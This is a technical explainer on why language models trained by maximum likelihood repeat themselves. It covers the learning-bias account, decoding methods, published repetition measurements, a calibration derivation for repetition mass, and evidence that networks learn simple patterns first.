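# Why language models trained by maximum likelihood overestimate repetition: the learning-bias account

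## How language models are trained, and how they come to repeat themselves

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Such models tend to repeat themselves. They often overestimate, relative to human writing, how likely a word already in the text is to appear again. In the worst case, a model falls into a repetition loop, generating the same phrase or sentence over and over until the output reaches its length limit. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) proposes one of several explanations, the learning-bias account, which holds that models learn simple repetitive patterns first and that these patterns still dominate their predictions when training stops.

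### From prefix to probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, put the vocabulary of Qwen3.8, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about 248,000 entries. The tokens that come before the one to predict form the prefix. From the prefix the network computes a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

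$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

$u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the step in *Speech and Language Processing* with a four-word vocabulary and the prefix "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The top prediction is the token with the highest probability, here "all".

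Most large language models are transformers, a type of network whose central operation is attention. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every earlier position and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A word from hundreds of tokens back can therefore directly influence the next prediction, which makes it easy for the model to copy earlier text.

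### Training, checkpoints and when to stop

In the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal weights so that the actual next tokens get as much probability as possible. This is maximum-likelihood training. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

$$L_t = -\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

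where $x_t$ is the token that really came next. If the real continuation of "So long and thanks for" is "all", the loss in the four-word example is 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. Training lowers the average over all positions. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the weights with the lowest average loss are also the weights that give the text as a whole its highest probability, so minimising cross-entropy and maximising likelihood are the same thing.

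During training, the prefix always consists of text written by people, called a golden prefix. Even when the network predicts the wrong word, the training procedure continues with the right one, a practice known as teacher forcing. When the model generates text on its own, each token it produces is added to the prefix without correction, so it soon works from a generated prefix.

Training proceeds in steps. Each step computes the average loss on a batch of text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, a method called gradient descent. An epoch is one full pass through the training text. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given step, so that they can later test what the model could do at that point.

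A model can learn different kinds of text at very different rates. Zhang and colleagues converted a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 to read single bytes instead of tokens, and retrained it in two stages of 2,077 and 6,761 steps. On English text kept out of training, the loss fell from 4.43 to 0.58 bits per byte within the first hundred steps and barely changed after that. On Chinese text, it started lower, at 3.02, but was still 2.02 after a hundred steps and reached 0.74 only at the end of the run.

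The loss on such withheld text is the validation loss. It normally falls for a while, then rises as the network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Early stopping ends training before that rise, for instance at the minimum of the validation loss, as in Guan and Huang's example. But the validation loss is an average over all tokens, so at its minimum, training may have progressed further on some kinds of token than on others. Developers still stop early, though not always by this criterion. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a 2026 post about a corrective training method, uses the share of examples in which the wanted token already scores higher than the unwanted one. The company typically stopped when this share reached 35 per cent, because longer training tended to damage the model.

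Chat models also go through instruction tuning, which applies the same cross-entropy loss to questions and good answers. Preference alignment then trains them, often by reinforcement learning, towards responses that people rate more highly. Maximum-likelihood training is therefore not the only possible cause when a chat model of 2026 repeats itself.

### Turning probabilities into text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Beam search approximates the most probable continuation by keeping a fixed number of partial continuations, extending each one, and retaining those with the highest total probability.

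Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" 44 per cent of the time. The tail of the distribution contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make a text incoherent. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show the two extremes with the prompt "The city of Paris is", which greedy decoding completes with "the capital of France" and pure sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

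In practice people use something in between. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed this method.

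An invented example shows how greedy decoding gets stuck. Suppose that after the prefix "The whales swam north. The", a model gives "whales" a probability of 0.30, "animals" 0.25, and spreads the rest over many other words. Greedy decoding writes "whales". Suppose the top predictions after that are "swam", "north", a full stop and "The". The text has then returned to the same choice, and if the probabilities are much the same, the output reads "The whales swam north. The whales swam north. The whales swam north." At these probabilities, sampling would pick "whales" three times running in less than 3 per cent of cases. Greedy decoding does so every time because it always takes the most probable word, even when its lead is only five points. The problem is worse in real models, since each repetition tends to raise the probability of the next.

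Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. They had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

| Text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
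| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 continuations) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a low value means the model assigns the text high probability. The perplexity of 12.38 for human text corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 per cent per token, and the 1.50 for greedy output to about 67 per cent. Beam search appears to loop less than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute the falling loop rate of wider beams largely to shorter output. In one of their examples, beam search continues a story about unicorns in the Andes by naming a Mexican university, then keeps repeating the name.

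### How common repetition is in current open models

GPT-2 is now outdated, and so is greedy decoding for most purposes. Jurafsky and Martin write that large language models do not use greedy decoding in practice because it produces generic and repetitive text. Newer models using other decoding methods still produce loops, but less often, and the rate depends heavily on the task.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran several open models with their developers' recommended sampling settings. They counted text as a loop only if the same span occurred at least five times in a row, covering at least 60 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, looped in 7 per cent of its answers to prose-writing prompts and in 16 per cent of its answers to prompts for structured output such as JSON records, tables or logs. Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers,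 looped in 0 and 21 per cent respectively.

Newer models also loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on long factual lists. With the reasoning mode off, the four models looped in 7, 8, 4 and 1 of 64 generations each. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. These prompts are not a fair sample of ordinary use. On two control prompts, the US states and the chemical elements, none of 128 generations looped. Models also loop in reasoning traces, and Liquid AI found loops in 22.9 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's responses to reasoning-heavy prompts under greedy decoding.

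Larger models repeat themselves less, but the problem persists. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a newly sampled token extended a run of at least four tokens that had already occurred earlier in the text. This happened at 12.4 per cent of steps across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, though some of the repetition was legitimate because the prompts included refrains and exact copying. The rates were lower for models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

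Sampling settings also affect how much repetition users see, and can hide the model's tendency to repeat without changing the model. On structured prompts, 54 of 360 generations from Llama-3.1-8B looped up to the length limit under the recommended settings, and none did under pure sampling at temperature 1. However, pure sampling also reduced the share of outputs with at least 90 per cent of the requested items from 52.8 to 23.1 per cent. Nucleus sampling can make a loop inescapable. Chen and Wang prove that with $p$ at 0.9, a repeated token that reaches a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate left.

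The other common device is the repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Weidmann and colleagues describe such controls as ubiquitous in the software that runs open models. The penalty applies whether the model is looping or the text needs the same word again. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised it to 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. In one attempt, the model replaced the command `writeln!`, which was penalized by then, with the nonexistent `writable!`. A low loop rate in a finished product may therefore reflect the decoding settings as much as the model's probabilities.

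### The puzzle

Maximum-likelihood training fits a model to human text, which hardly ever loops. Overestimating repetition increases the loss. Suppose people repeat an earlier word 5 per cent of the time after a certain kind of prefix. A model that predicts a repeat with probability 0.05 has an average loss of 0.199 on whether a repeat comes next, while a model that predicts 0.10 has a loss of 0.215. The loss is lowest at the true frequency, so a model trained to this minimum everywhere would not overestimate repetition on text like its training data.

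Models repeat themselves partly because the most probable text is not typical text. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that language is similar, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep using less predictable words. Loops under greedy decoding therefore don't prove that a model's probabilities are wrong, and pure sampling from GPT-2 Large produced loops no more often than people do. However, loops are extreme events, and their absence doesn't show that the probabilities of single repeated words are right. Guan and Huang report that models are biased towards repetition even after prefixes from human-written text ("golden prefixes"), where the model's earlier mistakes can't be the cause.

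Repetition has four main proposed explanations. The learning-bias account holds that models learn simple repetitive patterns first, and that training stops while these patterns still outweigh the others. The error-accumulation account holds that mistakes during generation enter the prefix and lead to further mistakes, until the prefix no longer resembles anything from training. The self-reinforcement account holds that each repetition of a sentence in the context makes another one more probable. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to repetition in the training text. The question is still open. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) notes that nobody had yet weighed explanations from the training data against explanations from the trained network across a broad range of independently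 trained models.

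## What it means to overestimate repetition

The claim that a language model overestimates repetition can mean at least four things, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A token is repetitive if it also occurs within a stated window before it, such as the previous 128 tokens. The model's repetition mass at position $t$, written $m_t$, is the total probability it gives to the tokens in that window. If the window contains only "whales", "swam" and "north", with probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, then $m_t$ is 0.30. The observed value $r_t$ is 1 if the actual next token is repetitive and 0 if it is new, so its average over a text is the share of tokens that are repetitive.

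Overestimation is measured against what people write, which can differ from what they expect to read. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, collected people's next-word guesses for passages built from repeated spans. People and GPT-2 made similar predictions when a span first appeared, but their predictions soon diverged when it was repeated. Because the span did recur, a high probability for its words was correct, whatever people guessed.

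### Four claims

| Claim | What it compares | Prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Excess average mass | The average repetition mass with the share of actual next tokens that are repetitive | Golden |
| Excess mass before new tokens | The repetition mass where the actual next token is new with the mass a perfect model would have there | Golden |
| Repetitive top predictions | The share of top predictions that are repetitive with the share of actual next tokens that are | Golden |
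| Repetitive output | The amount of repetition in generated text with the amount in human text of the same length | Generated |

Taken most literally, "overestimating repetition" means assigning it too much probability on average. Guan and Huang describe repetition probabilities as overestimated, but their analysis on golden prefixes counts top predictions rather than summing probabilities.

Even a perfect model puts some probability on repetition just before a new word, because the prefix rarely determines which word comes next. Positive repetition mass at these positions is therefore not an error in itself, and any excess must be measured against the probability a perfect model would assign.

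Repetitive output reflects the decoding method and the generated prefix as well as the model's probabilities.

### A calibrated model with repetitive top predictions

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose that after a certain kind of prefix, people reuse one particular word from the context 30 per cent of the time and use each of 35 new words 2 per cent of the time. A perfectly calibrated model gives these same probabilities, so its repetition mass equals the true rate of 0.30.

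Measured by its top prediction, however, the model repeats the word at all of these positions, while people repeat it at 30 per cent. The top prediction is wrong at the other 70 per cent, where people choose a new word. The repeated word is still the best single guess, because it is right 30 per cent of the time and each alternative only 2 per cent. Greedy decoding from this model would always repeat the word, while pure sampling would repeat it at the human rate.

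Top predictions can also repeat less often than people do. If 40 words from the context each have a probability of 0.01, and six new words each have 0.10, people repeat 40 per cent of the time but the top prediction is never repetitive. The direction of the gap depends on whether the probability of repetition is concentrated on a few words or spread over many. In ordinary prose, probability is probably more concentrated among repeated words than among new ones. A window of 128 tokens holds at most 128 different tokens, usually including very common ones such as "the" and the comma, while new tokens come from the whole remaining vocabulary. Even a perfect model's top predictions can therefore be expected to repeat somewhat more often than people do.

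### Why the average should be right at a training optimum

The cross-entropy loss penalizes excess average mass. The following derivation is original, not a published result about repetition, though each step uses standard properties of the softmax function.

Give the model one extra adjustable number, $b$, and add it to the logit of every token that is already in the window. Let $c_w$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. The probability of token $w$ becomes

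$$P_b(w) = \frac{e^{u_w + b c_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v + b c_v}}$$

and the loss at position $t$, where the actual next token is $x_t$, is

$$L_t = -u_{x_t} - b\,r_t + \log \sum_v e^{u_v + b c_v}$$

Differentiating the last term with respect to $b$ gives the total probability of the tokens in the window, which is the repetition mass. So

$$\frac{dL_t}{db} = m_t - r_t$$

The gradient for the repetition bonus $b$, averaged over the training text, is the predicted repetition mass minus the observed repetition rate. If the predicted mass averages 0.40 and the observed rate is 0.30, the gradient is 0.10, so gradient descent lowers $b$. It stops changing $b$ only when the two averages are equal.

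This holds for crude models as well as good ones, so underfitting alone does not raise the average. A network that has learned almost nothing about which words recur, and when, still has the right average mass once $b$ has reached its best value.

The derivation also gives a minimum for how much any excess adds to the loss. The second derivative of the loss is $m_t(1-m_t)$, which is never more than ¼, so if the average mass is too high by $g$, adjusting $b$ alone would lower the average loss by at least $2g^2$ per token. For an excess of 0.10, that is at least 0.02 per token.

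Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument to explain false statements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probabilities of a set of responses by a factor $s$ and rescale the rest. At $s = 1$, the magnitude of the loss's slope equals the gap between the set's predicted and true probabilities, so a model with a gap is not at a minimum. They compare a match between these probabilities to a weather forecaster whose average forecast equals the average frequency of rain. This is a weaker requirement than rain on 20 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast, on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, and so on.

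Real transformers have no explicit parameter $b$, so the result applies to them only if their weights can reproduce its effect. This is plausible because of copying heads, attention heads that raise the probability of tokens already in the context. Two more general results also support it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor is close to calibrated if simple adjustments to its output cannot reduce the loss by much. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues consider this condition plausible for well-trained deep networks. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves a corresponding equivalence for language models. Neither result guarantees that a particular training run has found the adjustment for repetition.

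The match also holds only for the objective and text that the model was trained on. Penalties on large weights shift the optimum slightly, and reinforcement learning replaces the objective. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

### What this leaves open to the learning-bias account

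A model can predict the right amount of repetition on average and still make large errors at individual positions. Suppose people repeat 90 per cent of the time after half of all prefixes and 10 per cent of the time after the other half. An underfitted model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prefix predicts 0.50 everywhere, so its average is exactly right. But a perfect model's repetition mass would average 0.18 before new tokens and 0.82 before repetitive ones, so the underfitted model's is too high before new tokens and too low before repetitive ones. Whenever the overall average is right, the excess and the shortfall balance. A learning bias could produce such an error, but detecting it requires checking both kinds of position.

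Top predictions can also be wrong. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposition about a learner that must choose between one easy action and several hard ones that it cannot tell apart. Suppose there are 35 equally common contexts. In each, the easy action, repeating a word, is right 30 per cent of the time, and a new word specific to that context is right the other 70 per cent. Maximum-likelihood training then gives 0.30 to the repeated word and 0.02 to each new one. These are the same probabilities as in the calibrated example, but here the top prediction should have been a new word in every context. The average repetition mass is correct in both cases. Repetitive top predictions alone therefore can't show whether the text was hard to predict or the model had failed to learn something predictable.

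Excess average mass could also occur temporarily, before training reaches the optimum. A freshly initialised network spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 260,000 words, 128 words of context together get less than 0.05 per cent. Training first has to raise the repetition mass by a large factor. If only $b$ changed, and in small steps, it would approach its best value from below and never overshoot. But a real network changes millions of weights at once, so the mass may overshoot before other weights adjust, and stopping training at that moment would leave the excess in place. However, an average excess pushes $b$ in the same direction across the whole training text, which should make it one of the easier errors to correct, so the account would need some further explanation for an excess that lasts until early stopping.

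Finally, the derivation applies only to golden prefixes, not generated ones. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, show that a low loss guarantees little about generated text. In the worst case, the error in the average of any text property can grow with the square root of the product of text length and the model's excess loss per token. For the share of repeated tokens in a 200-token text, the bound allows any value when the loss is 0.0025 above the minimum. Braverman and colleagues also prove that fitting a single bonus for a property of whole texts would correct that property's average in the model's own samples and lower the loss. However, applying the bonus exactly requires summing over all possible texts, and next-token training has no parameter for it.

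### Measurements on golden prefixes

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity. Their metric, rep/$l$, is the share of the model's top predictions that occur in the previous $l$ words. When the model predicted each next word from the real article text, 62 per cent of its top predictions had appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49 per cent of the words in the articles.

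Welleck and colleagues conclude that maximum-likelihood training gives too much probability to sequences containing repeats. The metric doesn't establish this, because a calibrated model can have the same gap. They themselves point out that the likelihood objective depends little on which token ranks first. They also found that the top predictions on held-out text used 11,600 different words, while the articles used 18,900. A calibrated model could also produce this difference, because a rare word is seldom the single most likely choice, even when the model gives it the right probability.

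In the test results, the model's top prediction was repetitive at 62.7 per cent of positions, while the actual word was repetitive at 48.7 per cent. The top prediction was correct at 39.5 per cent of positions and a wrong repeat at 35.2 per cent, a rate labelled wrep in the paper. By subtraction, it was a correct repeat at 27.5 per cent and a correct new word at 12.0 per cent. The model therefore got about 56 per cent of the repetitive words right but only 23 per cent of the new ones. New words were much harder to predict, which fits the learning-bias account, but they would be harder for a perfect model too.

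The same figures don't show how often the model predicted a repeat where a new word belonged. A wrong repeat may replace either a new word or a different repeated word, and wrep counts both. The published rates are compatible with the model predicting a repeat at anywhere from 27 to 69 per cent of the positions where the true word was new. Guan and Huang do separate these positions in their training curves for GPT-2, but the curves are again based on the model's top predictions.

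If the average mass had also been too high by the same 14 points as the top predictions, a repetition bonus alone would have cut the model's test perplexity from 25.64 to below 24.7. The bonus is a single number, so although training could in principle have missed a gain that large, it seems unlikely.

Much of the repetition that models predict is correct. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines tokens that a small and a large model predict almost equally well, although their contexts are rare in the training text. For 61 per cent of these tokens, the preceding token had appeared earlier in the sequence, followed by the same token, compared with 11.2 per cent elsewhere in the corpus. Copying from the context was enough to get these tokens right, so a model that repeated less there would have predicted them less well.

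A direct test would add up the probability a model gives to all tokens in the window at each position of a held-out text, then compare these totals with the actual repetition rate, both overall and separately for positions with low and high totals. No such measurement of current models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence that models overestimate repetition on average remains indirect.

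### Measurements on generated text

Several metrics of repetition in generated text have similar names but measure different things. Guan and Huang's R-$l$ is the share of generated tokens that occur in the previous $l$ tokens. Welleck and colleagues' rep/$l$ is the same share for the model's top predictions when it is given prefixes from the reference text. Distinct-$n$ is the number of different n-grams (sequences of $n$ tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams, and seq-rep-$n$ is one minus this ratio for a single continuation. Researchers often compute distinct-$n$ over a whole collection of texts, where it also falls when separate texts share phrases.

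In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on Wikitext-103 with 50-token prefixes and 100-token continuations. They measured the share of single tokens (rep-1) and four-token sequences (rep-4) that were repeated within each text.

| Text | rep-1 | rep-4 | Distinct-1 over the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
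| Written by people | 29.92% | 1.14% | 3.41% |
| Greedy decoding | 71.03% | 50.93% | 1.15% |
| Beam search | 77.02% | 61.69% | 1.12% |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 34.80% | 1.73% | 2.23% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 38.41% | 2.78% | 2.06% |

Greedy decoding repeats single tokens more than twice as often as human text does, and four-token sequences 45 times as often. The two sampling methods come much closer to the human rate but still exceed it. Part of that excess would appear even with a calibrated model. In the example with one repeated word at probability 0.30 and 35 new words at 0.02 each, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ drops five of the new words, which raises the probability of repetition from 0.30 to 0.33.

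The distinct-1 column is less reliable because the collections differ in size. Jiang and colleagues also report the number of different tokens in each collection, and these counts imply about 1.1 million tokens of generated text but about 560,000 of human text. Distinct-1 falls as a collection grows, because common words recur, so the comparison favours the human text. Top-k sampling produced more different tokens than people did, 24,840 against 19,034, but from about twice as much text.

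Tuning the decoding method can also bring a model's rate of repetition close to the human rate. In Guan and Huang's results on Wikitext-103, 41.23 per cent of the tokens that GPT-2 generated by greedy decoding had occurred in the previous 16 tokens, compared with 19.40 per cent with nucleus sampling and 17.38 per cent in human text. But they had chosen $p$ for nucleus sampling so that repetition within 64 tokens would be as close as possible to the human rate. The near match therefore shows that a suitable setting exists, but can't show that the model's own probabilities were right.

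Pure sampling is a better test because it draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large produced loops 0.22 per cent of the time under pure sampling, no more often than people do. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 was enough to raise the rate to 0.66 per cent.

The low rate of loops under pure sampling rules out a very large excess of repetition, but not a moderate one. The shortest loop Holtzman and colleagues counted, a two-token phrase three times in a row, requires four tokens to repeat in succession after the phrase first appears. If each had a 5 per cent chance of repeating, independently of the others, this would happen about 6 times in a million attempts. Doubling each chance to 10 per cent would raise this to 100 in a million, or about one loop in every 10,000 passages that could end in one. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages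 per method, too few to reveal the difference. Sampled text may also have errors in the other direction. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2's samples became less predictable as they grew longer, with the equivalent perplexity rising from 23.7 to 61.2.

Definitions of a loop vary so much that rates from different papers are hard to compare. Holtzman and colleagues require three repetitions, and Chen and Wang require five. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times, a threshold suited to the long reasoning traces they studied. On problems from a US school mathematics contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of its responses at low temperature, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. Looping fell as the temperature rose in every reasoning model they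 tested. Several instruction-tuned models rarely looped.

Recent studies of vocabulary have found that text sampled without modification is not much more repetitive than human writing. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that two standard measures of lexical diversity come reasonably close to human values at a temperature of 1.0. One of them, MTLD, is the average length of a stretch of text before its words become too repetitive. A repetition penalty of just 1.05 raised it to more than four times the human average. If the model had been substantially overestimating repetition, such a mild penalty should have brought its text closer to human writing, but it made the text far too varied.

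Low temperature does not always make newer models repetitive. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measures diversity in English and Czech as the share of different words in a moving window of 100 words. With one exception, diversity was no higher at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, but several Anthropic models were close to human text at both settings.

The newest model in a recent comparison of much longer texts no longer repeats long passages more than people do. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared 100 long texts from each of four OpenAI models with Project Gutenberg books of similar length. The earlier models produced many long, uninformative repetitions. GPT-5's texts averaged about 600,000 characters, and their longest repeated passages grew with text length at about the human rate. A broader measure covering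 repeated sequences of all lengths still separated GPT-5 from human writing, and Tanaka-Ishii interprets the difference as weaker reuse of earlier material by GPT-5. These models' training went well beyond maximum likelihood, so the result describes their output but doesn't show what probabilities a model trained only by maximum likelihood would give to repeated words.

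## The learning-bias argument and the GPT-2 experiment behind it

An underfitted network makes errors at individual positions, but underfitting alone does not explain why these errors should favour repetition. Guan and Huang explain it by the order in which the network learns. Their argument is informal and comes down to five claims:

1. Networks trained by gradient descent fit simple patterns before complex ones.
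2. Repeating words from the context is one of these simple patterns.
3. Until the network has learned the exceptions, repetition dominates its predictions after every kind of prefix, including prefixes after which people write a new word.
4. Training stops before the network has learned enough of the exceptions.
5. The remaining excess shows up as repetition in generated text.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If copying were a complex pattern, learning simple patterns first would not favour it, and the early imbalance would disappear with long enough training, whatever its cause. Theorems and many experiments support the general claim that simple patterns are learned first, though mostly for small networks and images. The claim that repetition is a simple pattern is a hypothesis, and the rest of the argument relies heavily on one experiment with GPT-2.

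### Unequal learning speeds

Gradient descent can learn two things at very different speeds even when neither is hard to represent. Take a model with two independent weights and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1 (w_1 - w_1^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 (w_2 - w_2^*)^2$$

Here $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$ are the best values of the weights, and each $\lambda$ sets how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. The slope for a weight is $\lambda(w - w^*)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining error. A weight that starts at zero has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of the distance after $t$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, the two weights progress as follows:

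| Steps | Fraction learned, λ = 1 | Fraction learned, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 420 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The slow weight needs about 420 steps to get as far as the fast one gets in 20. It eventually catches up, so the lag affects the finished model only if training stops before then.

Suppose the fast weight is a general bonus for words already in the context, and the slow weight is a correction for contexts where people avoid repeating themselves. If the best bonus is 2 and the best correction is −3, a repeated word in such a context should get a net score of −1. After 20 steps, it gets about +1.5. Guan and Huang have this kind of dominance in mind.

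In a real network, however, the two weights would not be independent. While the correction is missing, training also lowers the bonus, which keeps the average prediction right but leaves individual predictions wrong.

The same formula applies to a simple language model. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyse a model that predicts each word only from the word before it, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. They show that $\lambda$ is the frequency of the preceding word in this model. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of a text and "whales" 0.01 per cent, the share of the remaining error that each step removes is 500 times larger after "the" than after "whales". The model learns what follows common words first simply because those words occur more often.

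The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, can reduce this difference. Adam, the optimizer used for most language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its slopes. Kunstner and Bach study a simplified stand-in for Adam called sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In the two-weight example, if the best value for each weight is 1 and each step is 0.05, both weights reach it after 20 steps, whatever their $\lambda$. For word frequencies like those in real text, Kunstner and Bach calculate that sign descent needs about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent at common vocabulary sizes.

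Although the weights of a deep network interact, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that, under some conditions, its training error separates into components that shrink independently, each at its own rate. The rates depend on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. A component's error shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, which is almost the same as $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small. The standard derivation assumes infinitely wide layers, which keep the kernel fixed throughout training. The review *Spectral methods* (2026) accordingly presents the formula as an explanation "for certain situations". GPT-2's layers have finite width and its internal representations change during training, so the formula illustrates how a learning bias could arise but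 doesn't predict which patterns GPT-2 learns first.

### Evidence that simple patterns come first

Guan and Huang start from a result in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018). Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network on 200 evenly spaced points from a curve that was the sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the input range and the fastest 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and fitting it would have reduced the loss far more.

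This tendency to fit low frequencies first is called spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues also randomly changed the weights of trained networks, and the fast waves degraded before the slow ones. They conclude that fast waves require finely tuned weights, which occupy a small part of the space of possible weights.

Their theoretical explanation applies to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. They prove that the wave components of such a network weaken as the frequency $k$ rises. For a $d$-dimensional input, the strength falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost all directions, though it can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in a few. Strong high-frequency components require large weights, and gradient descent enlarges weights only gradually.

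In another experiment, they trained a network to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits, but added a rapid ripple to the target values. The validation loss, measured against the clean targets, fell early and then rose as the network began to fit the ripple. Stopping at the lowest point was right in this case because everything the network learned later was noise. Guan and Huang's argument, however, requires that some of what the network learns late be real structure, such as the contexts in which people introduce a new word.

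Simplicity bias is a broader idea. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks at each stage of training with a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of its inputs. Most tasks were two-way choices about images, such as whether one showed an animal or an object. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's success. At the end of this phase in one task, it explained 80 per cent of the network's information about the correct answers, whereas an equally informative random classifier would have explained 31 per cent.

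Nakkiran and colleagues also found that networks retain the simple classifier as training continues, in the sense that they still perform well on the cases it got right. This doesn't imply that early patterns go on dominating or that an excess of repetition will last, because a network can keep a simple rule where it works and still drop it where it fails.

The best-documented learning order in language models concerns short word patterns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that a model's predictions first follow the overall frequency of each word, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of three-word sequences. The order holds across model sizes and architectures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) connects this to work on images. Once a model represents tokens as vectors, the frequencies of short sequences correspond to simple statistics of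 those vectors, such as averages and covariances, and networks tend to learn such statistics before more complex ones. This is good evidence that language models learn simple patterns first, but it doesn't directly support the claim about repetition, because copying a word from 200 tokens back is not a short word pattern.

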